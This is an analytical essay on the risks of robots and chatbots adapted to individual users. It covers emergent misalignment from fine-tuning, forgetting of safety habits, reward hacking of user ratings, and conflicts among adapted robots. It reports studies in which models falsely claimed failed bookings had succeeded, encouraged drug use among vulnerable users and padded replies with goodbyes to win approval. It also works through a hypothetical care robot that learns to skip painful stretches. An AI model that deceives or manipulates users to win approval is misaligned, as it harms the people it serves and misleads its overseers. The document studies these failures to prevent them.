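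For a kitchen robot, the loss of refusals may be a bigger concern than malicious behaviour, because the robot can hurt a toddler just by handing over a knife when asked.

Careless data are the hardest kind to assess. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training language models on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than training them on obviously wrong advice. When they varied the proportion of bad examples, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment with health advice, whereas with code it took 75%.

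An owner who swings a knife past someone's hand while guiding the arm is also giving a subtly wrong example. A language model has been trained on a lot of text that connects bad advice with bad characters, but it isn't clear that a VLA connects a sloppy arm movement with anything similar. It may only copy the movement, which would endanger people nearby when the robot handles a knife but would not make it careless with the stove.

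### Early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment often results from training for too long. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. They counted a model as misaligned if its answers on unrelated topics were significantly worse than those of the secure-code copy. They ran the training twice for each open model, and only two of the twelve were misaligned in both runs, with three more misaligned in one.

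For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last saved checkpoint before the difference became significant. By that checkpoint, the model had acquired at least 90% of its final skill at the training task in five runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, reached 93% after 8 of 40 steps, when it was still no worse than its secure-code copy.

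Early stopping failed when the training topic was closer to the test questions. After training on reckless medical advice, all twelve models in that experiment became misaligned before reaching 90% of the task skill, on average at 39%. Many of the test questions concern harm and safety, so part of this result may reflect the trained behaviour itself rather than emergent misalignment as Domingues and colleagues define it.

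"Not significantly worse" can mean that the test was too small to detect a difference, and Schreiber and Goldstein chose the safe checkpoints with the same benchmark they used to report the success. The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B misbehaved about as much as the fully trained one when they used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a model can pass an ordinary test and still tend to misbehave.

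OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so GPT-4o was trained at 3% of the default learning rate instead. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task skill. A robot maker could use the same approach for personal policies if they still learn the owner's chore well at the lower rate.

The two studies differ on whether small models are safer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and their most susceptible model had 14 billion. The training data probably explain part of the difference. Insecure code was one of the weaker datasets at causing misalignment in Domingues and colleagues' tests, while bad medical advice affected models of every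 size that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. A VLA with 3 or 4 billion weights could therefore still be affected.

Early stopping also takes more work for a robot. Schreiber and Goldstein could score a checkpoint on 720 written answers, whereas testing a robot in a kitchen requires someone to reset the kitchen between attempts. Testing eight checkpoints of a personal policy with 50 attempts each would take 20 hours at three minutes per attempt, and would measure only how well the robot does the chore. Both forgetting studies used a fixed number of training steps for each task, so they do not show whether stopping sooner would have saved the old skills.

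### Forgetting a safety behaviour

None of these four safety studies tested a robot, so their percentages do not show how often a VLA would break a safety rule after an owner has taught it a harmless chore. To measure that, an evaluator would have to put the policy in the same risky situations before and after the training, for example with a child-sized dummy reaching into the knife drawer. Comparing the result with a control copy of the policy, trained further on the maker's data instead, would show whether the owner's data caused any change.

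Until then, the forgetting experiments may be the better guide to what could go wrong in a home. Robots learn some safety behaviour in the same way as other skills. Suppose a maker has taught its robot, by demonstration, to hold still when a hand enters the drawer. An owner then trains it to fold towels, using only new demonstrations, none of which show a hand entering a drawer. Zhu and colleagues taught a policy to hang up a cup, then trained it on three other tasks, and its score at hanging up the cup fell to zero. If the robot's habit of holding still is equally fragile, training it to fold towels could remove that habit. The second premise of the argument for risk, that training changes behaviour in other situations, is therefore well supported for skills and plausible for safety.

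The effect could be smaller. A habit of caution that appears in thousands of pretraining recordings may be harder to erase than a task learned from 500 demonstrations, and careful owners may reinforce it with their own demonstrations. Replay could also protect it, but only if the stored demonstrations include situations such as a hand in a drawer. If the maker stores only the most popular chores, replay would protect table-wiping but omit the rare situations in which a mistake does the most harm.

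## What goes wrong when one user's approval is the target

A robot may no longer hold still when a hand enters a drawer because its new training did not reward that behaviour. Training can also cause harm through the behaviour it does reward. Personal policies often learn from ratings, corrections or silence, which are only proxies for what the user wants. A low rating shows that the user is displeased but not why. A correction shows that the user noticed a mistake and thought it worth fixing. A user who says nothing may be satisfied, busy or in another room.

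### A care robot that skips the stretches

Suppose a care robot leads someone through daily exercises after a knee operation and asks for a rating from 0 to 10 after each session. Some of the stretches hurt. They restore movement in the knee, but only over several weeks, so the pain lowers today's rating and the benefit does not raise it. Training could then go as follows:

1. The robot's behaviour varies a little from day to day. Sometimes it accepts an excuse and skips a stretch.
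2. The user gives those sessions higher ratings.
3. Training makes whatever came before a high rating more likely, so the robot skips stretches more often.
4. The next round starts from this policy, and its variations include sessions with even fewer stretches.
5. The maker calculates the per-user gain from the same ratings and records an improvement.

Training on ratings can also do good, and a model with two settings shows when the harm outweighs it. Let c be how clearly the robot explains the exercises and s how many stretches it skips. With invented numbers, each unit of c raises the rating A by 2 and the recovery B by 1, while each unit of s raises the rating by 3 and lowers the recovery by 2. A small training step of size η moves each setting in proportion to its effect on the rating, so c rises by 2η and s by 3η. The results are

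ΔA = 2 × 2η + 3 × 3η = 13η,

ΔB = 1 × 2η − 2 × 3η = −4η.

In general, ΔA = η‖∇A‖², which is never negative, while ΔB = η ∇A · ∇B, which can have either sign. If a skipped stretch raised the rating by less than 1 point, the clearer explanations would outweigh the lost exercise. But eventually the robot can't explain any better, and then it can raise the rating only by skipping stretches.

Mixing approval with another reward reduces the problem only if the mixture is right. In Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, each client in a federated system trains on

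R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k,

where R_k⁰ is the reward from the task itself, H_k is the user's feedback and λ sets how much the feedback counts. If a completed stretch earns 1 point of task reward and skipping it raises the feedback by 2 points, skipping pays whenever λ is above 0.5. The server then averages the clients' updates, so other patients' robots would move slightly towards skipping too. Fan and colleagues offer convergence guarantees, but these concern the combined reward and do not depend on whether the feedback reflects any benefit. Their experiments used film ratings and film reviews, with no robots.

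### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has trained a chatbot for approval and measured the effect with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes as its signal the heart emoji, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. Hearts looked like a sensible choice because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, and replies that scored well for hearts generally scored well for helpfulness too.

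The team trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version trained less hard for hearts received 9.7% more than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

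Han and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off, since training effort directed at hearts is not available for helpfulness. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it comes from a model of annotators' opinions. The chatbot's goodbyes are clearer evidence of gaming. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the version trained hardest for hearts, which sometimes said goodbye in every turn. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Similarly, a care robot that gets its best ratings when a session ends could learn to end sessions early.

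Using real reactions instead of predicted ones does not remove the problem. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that signals from users reflect their real preferences and so reduce the risk that training exploits a reward model's errors. In a live test, training on these signals raised time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. But time in the app is also a proxy, and it doesn't show whether viewers were glad they stayed.

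### Advice for the few who reward it

Users approve of different things, and a system that can tell them apart can please each in a different way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. Training made approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next round of conversations. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations across four uses: talking about personal problems, booking travel, deciding whether to do something risky, and discussing politics.

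At first, every simulated user could be manipulated, and the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure earned a thumbs down. A kitchen robot that treats silence as approval has a similar incentive to hide a chipped cup at the back of the cupboard.

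In a second experiment, on personal problems, most users approved of good advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even without being told that these users were gullible.

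Such behaviour is hard to detect because it barely changes the average reward. Suppose approval earns +1 and disapproval −1. If the model gives everyone good advice and only the vulnerable 2% of users disapprove, it earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average. Encouraging only that 2% raises the average to 1, although the advice to one user in fifty has become dangerous. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also did not detect the change, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

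The safeguards often failed. Adding safety examples did little in the conversations about personal problems, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. In the booking task, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harm, and they describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. In a footnote, they predict that the effects would be worse if each user had a separate adapter, such as a LoRA add-on. That is plausible, because a personal policy gets all its ratings from one person and does not have to learn whom to target. But one person rating a daily session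 provides only 365 ratings a year, whereas Williams and colleagues prepared 3,200 opening situations for each type of conversation. With so few ratings, a robot learning from one user would probably not discover an elaborate deception, though it could easily discover that skipping a stretch pleases its user.

### Later tests of manipulation

More recently, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* whether language models exploit vulnerable people when given a reason to. They had 15 models act as companies' chat assistants in 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed in only one sentence, which might say that money was extremely tight in one message and not an issue in the other.

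Fourteen models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Across the nine open models, the sales goal increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those without money worries. The corresponding figure for distress was 6.7 points. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol showed no significant effect, so such targeting is not inevitable. The study gave the models their goal in a written instruction and did not train them on approval, so it doesn't replicate Williams and colleagues' result. It does suggest one reason their filter worked poorly. Without special training, language models identified exploitative sales pitches with an average accuracy of at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone.

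People may not notice that an adviser is working against them. Jiang and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so a maker that relied on ratings would have kept those advisers.

Counting manipulative remarks is also a poor substitute for measuring harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health. According to Jiang and colleagues, the experiments had 10,101 participants, and a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. For the care robot, the relevant measurement is how far the patient can bend the knee.

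### When the robot changes the user's mind

Besides learning to exploit the user's ratings, the robot could change what the user wants. After two months of hearing from the robot that the stretches are optional, a patient may sincerely believe it and prefer a robot that skips them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function, R. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can therefore score well under one state of mind and badly under another, and the system's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as the surroundings.

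In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to a positive total from the third step on, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time is rewarded for converting him.

The numbers alone don't show what is wrong with this. Suppose a patient hates the first exercise session and gives it −100, but comes to enjoy exercise and gives every later session +100. The mathematics is the same, but most people would call this change an improvement. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story can make the influence in their own example seem desirable. Someone therefore has to decide which version of the user should judge, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

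| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| The user at the start | Can lock in views the user would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping the user develop further |
| The user at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
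| The user at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every possible version, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

The last answer could leave the robot unable to act, although it sounds the safest. A patient who starts out hating the stretches might prefer no robot to one that insists on them, even if the same patient would thank it three months later. Choosing one version in advance seems more practical for a course of treatment with a clear goal. The patient and a physiotherapist could agree, before the pain starts, on the exercises and on what would justify changing them. This works less well for a companion robot that stays for ten years, because the agreement would bind someone whose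 life may have changed completely.

Frequent retraining doesn't solve this problem. Once Bob believes the theories, he will ask for more of them each time the system collects his preferences, and the patient who has learned to dislike the stretches will ask for fewer.

### A changed mind or a corrupted memory

When a robot stores preferences as notes, an apparent change in preference may not have come from the user. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies this problem in language-model assistants with long-term memory. If an assistant has a note that its user likes detailed explanations and then reads that the user wants short ones, the user may have changed their mind, may want short answers only for one purpose, or may be being sarcastic. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document.

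Simple rules look at how old the contradicted preference is and where the new sentence came from. Hossain and colleagues prove that the errors of any such rule satisfy

P(accept a false change) + P(reject a real change) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the smallest total variation distance that an attacker can achieve between false changes and real ones on those two features. With δ = 0.2, a rule that rejects 30% of real changes must accept at least 50% of the false ones in the worst case. Asking the user can beat this limit, because the answer provides new information, and it is worthwhile if the question costs little and the answer is usually reliable.

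The CAPTURE system uses the whole history of interactions and asks for clarification when it is too uncertain, at most about once in twelve interactions. It keeps lasting preferences separate from those for one situation or one day, and requires repeated evidence before overwriting a lasting one. On 480 test episodes, it followed 83.5% of real changes, and 11.5% of the attacks succeeded. A rule based only on the source followed 74.1% of real changes, and 20.0% of the attacks succeeded. When attackers adapted to CAPTURE, their success rate rose to 24.7%, making the simpler rule slightly more secure.

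A household robot might hear a visitor, a child or the television say that the pills belong on the low shelf, so it would also be useful for the robot to tell whether a change came from the user. But CAPTURE looks for changes that did not come from the user. If the robot talks a patient out of stretching, the patient has really changed their mind, and a system like CAPTURE would probably accept the change.

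### Personal context and risky requests

Even accurate memories can make a system less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (January 2026) gave the same harmful requests to language-model agents with and without memories of a user's everyday conversations. The memories were all harmless, but across five models and five memory systems, the agents with memories gave harmful answers 15.8% to 243.7% more often than those without. The share of harmful answers rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3% for GPT-4o, and from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

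Guo and colleagues propose that an agent uses what it remembers about a user to interpret a request as innocent. In their example, an agent that knows its user likes hiking treats a dangerous question as one about campfires. In a further test with GPT-4o, they added conversations on one theme, such as financial trouble, and harmful answers increased mainly for requests on related topics. This supports their explanation, because if longer prompts were the cause, the increase should have appeared on every topic.

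This seems to conflict with Litvak and Liu's finding that stored personal facts made harmful advice less common, but the two studies used different kinds of request. Litvak and Liu's models gave people advice, which personal facts can improve, whereas Guo and colleagues asked for things that the agents should have refused. A care robot will get both kinds of request. A note about chronic pain could help it suggest a better chair, but could also make a second dose of painkillers an hour after the first seem reasonable. This would differ from emergent misalignment because it involves no harmful training.

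### Correcting a misunderstanding or exploiting a rating

Personal data also correct mistakes. Suppose the patient has an old hip injury that isn't recorded in the shared policy, and one of the stretches makes it worse. The patient rates the stretch low, and training correctly removes it. But the ratings look the same as they would if the patient simply disliked stretching.

Personal data can teach a model what one user likes. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, gave a shared reward model ten training steps on each simulated user's own choices, which raised its average accuracy from 50.4% to 93.45%. The shared model had done little better than guessing, and caution about approval would not fix that. But the study measured agreement with the users' choices, not whether those choices were good for them. A model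 that predicts a patient's ratings more accurately also makes it easier to train a robot to exploit those ratings.

All these experiments used language models or recommendation systems. To separate the two effects on robots, researchers would need a measure of benefit that does not depend on approval. For the care robot, a physiotherapist could measure how far each patient can bend the knee, without knowing which policy the robot used. Three groups of patients would be enough for a first study:

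| Robot's policy | If ratings mainly correct mistakes | If training mainly exploits ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | Baseline | Baseline |
| Trained on the patient's ratings | Higher ratings and better recovery | Higher ratings and equal or worse recovery |
| Adapted by a physiotherapist who sees the same ratings and the patient's history | Recovery similar to the group above | Better recovery than the group above |

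More sessions with the same few patients would not show how recovery varies between people, so the number of patients matters. If knee movement has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, detecting a 5-degree difference between two groups takes about 2 × 7.84 × 10²/5² = 63 patients in each group, by the same convention as before.

Both effects could occur in the same study, and a group average would then hide them. The physiotherapist could therefore also review every exercise the robot dropped and judge whether dropping it was a correction, such as removing a stretch that hurts the patient's injured hip, or exploitation, such as removing one that the patient needs.

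Researchers could ask patients again after three months, showing them their knee measurements, to learn which early ratings they still stand by. The robot may have changed the patients' views by then, so researchers should compare their answers with those of the group whose robots never trained on ratings. If both groups started with similar views and knees in similar condition, but the patients whose robots trained on ratings now value the stretches much less than the other group does, the training has probably changed what they want.

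## When everyone's robot adapts at once

A care robot that skips stretches mainly harms its own patient, so a study can look at one patient and one robot at a time. Robots that share a corridor, a lift or a road also affect each other. The score J_k then depends on every robot's policy, so a gain measured while the other robots' policies stay fixed can turn into a loss when they adapt too.

### Two robots at a doorway

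Suppose two residents of an apartment building each own a delivery robot, and the robots often meet at a doorway that is too narrow for both. With their factory settings, both robots slow down and follow a rule about who goes first, and each loses 8 seconds on average. If one owner trains their robot to hurry, it usually gets through first and loses 5 seconds, while the other loses 12. If both robots hurry, they brake hard, back up and try again, and each loses 10 seconds.

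| | Robot B yields | Robot B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A yields | A loses 8 s, B loses 8 s | A loses 12 s, B loses 5 s |
| Robot A hurries | A loses 5 s, B loses 12 s | A loses 10 s, B loses 10 s |

When both robots hurry, the total delay per meeting rises from 16 to 20 seconds, and each owner loses 2 seconds. Testing the robots one at a time misses this loss, because each test shows a gain of 3 seconds. Adding the two results would wrongly suggest a 6-second reduction in the total delay.

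Testing the updates one after the other does not reveal the problem either. Once robot A hurries, robot B loses 12 seconds per meeting, so B's owner trains it to hurry too and correctly measures a gain of 2 seconds. Both owners have measured an improvement, yet both robots are slower than before any training, because each test leaves out the effect on the other robot. Training A slowed B by 4 seconds per meeting, and training B slowed A by 5.

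Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each robot does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both hurry than when both yield. A better learning algorithm would only lead to this outcome sooner, because each robot has correctly learned that hurrying shortens its owner's delay.

When two robots learn at the same time, each robot's experience goes out of date as the other changes. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this invalidates the usual guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good policy.

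The learning method can still affect how much damage selfish objectives do. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) tested robots with a selfish reward instead of one that matched the swarm's goal. The selfish reward favoured time without collisions and penalised time spent handling them. One algorithm performed dramatically worse with it, while the paper's own method performed as well as before. The paper has no explanation for this yet, so it is hard to know whether the method would be as robust at a doorway.

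### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which several AI systems can fail together. In miscoordination, the systems have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, they have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not, as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. The doorway example is a case of conflict. The paper stresses that matching each system to its own user's wishes does not prevent conflict when the users' interests differ.

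Robots can also miscoordinate by yielding too readily. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) found in simulation that agents using learned navigation policies could stall at a 1.5-metre doorway because they kept yielding to each other. The paper's method detects the deadlock and briefly coordinates a few of the agents, which restored traffic in both directions. A doorway rule therefore has to determine which robot goes first, as well as require robots to yield.

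Robots that adapt locally could also fail to coordinate because they have learned different conventions. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them move left. The two copies chose actions based on a vision model's descriptions of simulated scenes. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

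Either convention works if everyone follows it, so testing each model only among drivers from its own country could have missed the failure. Fine-tuning alone may have made the models worse, so a pair trained on the same country's rules would be a closer comparison. The test also used language models choosing from scene descriptions, so the failure rate doesn't carry over to robots. But robots from two households could clash in the same way if one has learned to pass people on the left and the other on the right.

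### Repeated meetings, rules and shared rewards

If the two robots at the doorway meet often, yielding can be in both owners' interest. Suppose each robot yields until the other hurries, and from then on always hurries when they meet. A robot that hurries first then saves 3 seconds once and loses 2 seconds at every later meeting. This saves time overall only if they meet again fewer than 1.5 times on average, and neighbours' robots may meet hundreds of times.

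This works only if the robots can recognise each other and their training accounts for later delays. Even then, they may not find the solution. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning agents typically fail to reach tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, even in a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper studies payments instead. At the doorway, a charge for hurrying worth slightly more than 3 seconds would make yielding the better choice, and nobody would pay it if both robots yielded.

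A simpler option is a traffic rule that gives right of way to robots leaving the lift. Makers could put the rule in a part of the software that local training cannot change, and owners could still train their robots to drive faster along an empty corridor. But a fixed rule also holds up a robot carrying urgent medicine. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) describes a more flexible method, in which each robot's preference among several strategies changes during the encounter until the robots can pass without a deadlock.

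A shared reward changes what the robots learn. Suppose training counts each second of the other robot's delay as β seconds of the robot's own. Hurrying past a yielding robot saves 3 seconds but delays the other by 4, so yielding is better once β exceeds 0.75. Against a robot that also hurries, hurrying saves 2 seconds but delays the other by 5, so yielding is better once β exceeds 0.4. Any β above 0.75 therefore makes yielding better in both cases. An owner who controls the training could still set β back to zero and save 3 seconds when the other robot yields.

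Robots can also exchange information about what they need. *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) considers robots that use a space one after another. The second robot shares its value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect from each possible state of the room. The first robot then adjusts its plan so that it finishes its own job and leaves the room in a useful state for the next. This requires no joint training, but the shared value function must be accurate. If one owner's robot exaggerated how much reward it would lose by waiting, other robots might accommodate it more than they would the neighbours' robots.

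### Selfish and considerate cars

Researchers have studied such conflicts more in traffic than in homes. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, analysed 7,636 real lane changes recorded by Waymo's automated cars. They classified the drivers' behaviour as cooperative or uncooperative, estimated the payoffs of each choice, and looked for social dilemmas, in which individual incentives conflict with the best joint result. They found dilemmas in about 4% of the events for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind it in the new lane. Most were prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts, in which cooperation is best for both drivers but risky for one who cooperates alone.

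If the same were true of corridors, most encounters would not resemble the doorway example. But the percentages depend on what counts as cooperative. Chung and colleagues also present the study as a demonstration of a method, because the recordings contain inaccuracies. They report that repeated encounters increased cooperation at every share of automated vehicles, but only in a simulation based on the estimated payoffs.

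Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested a shared reward in simulated traffic. Their main example has 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt in Germany. At first, human drivers chose all the routes. Then 40% of the vehicles became automated and learned their routes over 10,000 simulated days, with the reward

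r_i = −e_i − βm_i,

where e_i is vehicle i's own travel time and m_i is the delay it causes everyone else. To find m_i, the researchers reran each day's traffic without that vehicle. The table shows how average travel times changed compared with the period before automation.

| What the automated vehicles minimised | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own travel time (β = 0) | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
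| Also the delay to others (β = 0.1) | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

Unlike the hurried robots at the doorway, the selfish vehicles kept their gain when all of them adapted. Human drivers were worse off, which a survey of only the automated vehicles' owners would have missed. The social reward reduced the human drivers' loss by about a third. Psarou and colleagues say that it also helped the automated vehicles, but their extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between training runs. Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 points and reduced the automated vehicles' gain by 1.3 points.

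The researchers also gave the social reward to only some of the vehicles. When they chose the 10% whose routes affected total travel time the most, those vehicles' trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.21% shorter. When they chose 10% at random, the two groups' trips shortened by similar amounts, 3.45% with the social reward and 3.78% without it. The social reward may therefore mostly disadvantage the vehicles with the greatest influence on total travel time, whose owners would have a strong reason to switch it off.

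*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared six objectives, from altruistic to malicious, in a simulation of the Hungarian town of Csömör. A third of 1,200 drivers switched to automated vehicles, whose travel times improved by up to 5%. The effect on human drivers varied with the objective. All the automated vehicles in a run had the same objective, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when owners choose different ones.

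### One robot with several users

People who share a robot can also disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem for a robot that acts for N people, called its principals. Each person i has a private reward function R_i, which the robot has to infer from demonstrations. The robot tries to maximise a combination W(R_1, …, R_N), such as the sum of the rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. But each person wants to maximise only their own R_i, so they may gain by demonstrating something other than what they want.

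In general, no good rule can prevent people from gaining by giving dishonest demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, to the case where people care about their demonstrations mainly because the robot learns from them. A deterministic rule that never rewards dishonesty must either let one person decide everything or limit the robot to two possible outcomes.

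Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a robot that vacuums the living room once a day. Ana would like it to start at 6 p.m., Ben at 7 p.m. and Chloe at 11 p.m. The factory setting is 9 p.m. Three simple rules give different results:

| Rule | Start time | Hours from the ideal for Ana, Ben and Chloe | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 8 p.m. | 2, 1 and 3 | Demonstrate an extreme time |
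| Turn-taking | 6, 7 and 11 p.m. in rotation | 2, 1.7 and 3 on average | Make changes that outlast one's own turn |
| Veto over any change | 9 p.m. | 3, 2 and 2 | Block harmless changes to win a concession |

If the robot averages the times it is taught, Ana can get the 6 p.m. start she wants by starting it at noon during the teaching period, since noon, 7 p.m. and 11 p.m. average to 6 p.m. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows, in its second version of the game, that a computer can quickly calculate such an exaggeration for a common method of learning from demonstrations. In a small simulated grid world in the first version, one person's honest demonstration was the best choice when the other person wanted similar things, but not when their wishes had nothing in common.

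Using the median instead of the mean would set the time to 7 p.m., and Ana could not move it by asking for noon. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the median is only guaranteed to prevent such manipulation if each person has one ideal time and prefers times closer to it. That guarantee would fail if Chloe would accept either 11 p.m. or early morning but nothing in between. The median is also four hours from Chloe's ideal, so it may seem unfair even though nobody can game it.

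Turn-taking works where an average is useless, as with cups that should be either rim up or rim down. But if the robot keeps learning from use, Ana could run it ten times on her own day and supply most of its data. A veto suits cases where doing nothing is acceptable, such as keeping the robot out of someone's bedroom. Here a veto leaves the robot at 9 p.m., because any earlier time is worse for Chloe and any later time is worse for the other two. Chloe could also veto a new place for the shoes until the others accept 11 p.m., even though she doesn't mind the change.

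A user loses less by lying when the demonstration has no consequences for her. If Ana has to put up with the noise at noon, each dishonest day of teaching puts the vacuuming six hours from her ideal time. On each later day, the robot vacuums two hours closer to that time than it would if she had taught it honestly. With one week of teaching followed by 358 days of use, she loses 42 hours and gains 716, so lying leaves her better off. Honesty would be better only if she taught for more than a third as many days as the robot then worked by itself.

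Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always best if people care enough about the direct consequences of their demonstrations. In an example with three voters and three options, giving those consequences the same weight as the result of the vote reduced the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. These results are mathematical, and real families may be more honest than the model assumes, or may find ways to manipulate the robot that it leaves out.

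### Raising the share of adapted robots

In a large building, the effect of the hurried policy depends on how many robots use it. Let x be the share of robots that hurry, and suppose each robot meets the others at random. On average, a robot that yields loses 8 + 4x seconds per meeting, and a robot that hurries loses 5 + 5x. The average over all robots is 8 + x + x² seconds.

| Share that hurry | Delay if yielding | Delay if hurrying | Average delay |
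|---|---|---|---|
| One robot in a very large fleet | 8 s | 5 s | 8 s |
| 25% | 9 s | 6.25 s | 8.3 s |
| 50% | 10 s | 7.5 s | 8.75 s |
| 75% | 11 s | 8.75 s | 9.3 s |
| 100% | 12 s (for a single robot that yields) | 10 s | 10 s |

A robot that hurries loses 2 to 3 seconds less than one that yields, whatever share of the robots hurry. But once more than 60% hurry, even the hurrying robots lose more time than they did when every robot yielded.

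An ordinary randomised trial would not detect this. If a maker gave the hurried policy to a random half of the robots in a building, it would measure an average delay of 7.5 seconds for those robots and 10 seconds for the rest, and report a gain of 2.5 seconds. But 2 of those seconds come from longer delays for the robots that still yield. Giving the policy to every robot would delay each one by 2 seconds more than the original rule did.

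Testing one robot at a time can also make a good update look bad. If every robot in the building already hurries, one that learns to yield loses 12 seconds instead of 10, even though each robot would save 2 seconds if they all yielded. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about traffic, where selfish human drivers can cancel the benefit of considerate automated vehicles when those vehicles are few.

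A better test measures the gain at several shares of adapted robots, from a single robot to the whole fleet, and compares each result with a fleet in which none has adapted. Several shares are needed because the effect may not grow steadily. In a calculation for a small road network, *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that total costs fell overall as the share of altruistic vehicles rose, but the traffic pattern did not change over some ranges of that share. The maker should report results separately for users whose robots have adapted, users whose robots have not, and people who have no robot but use the same corridor.

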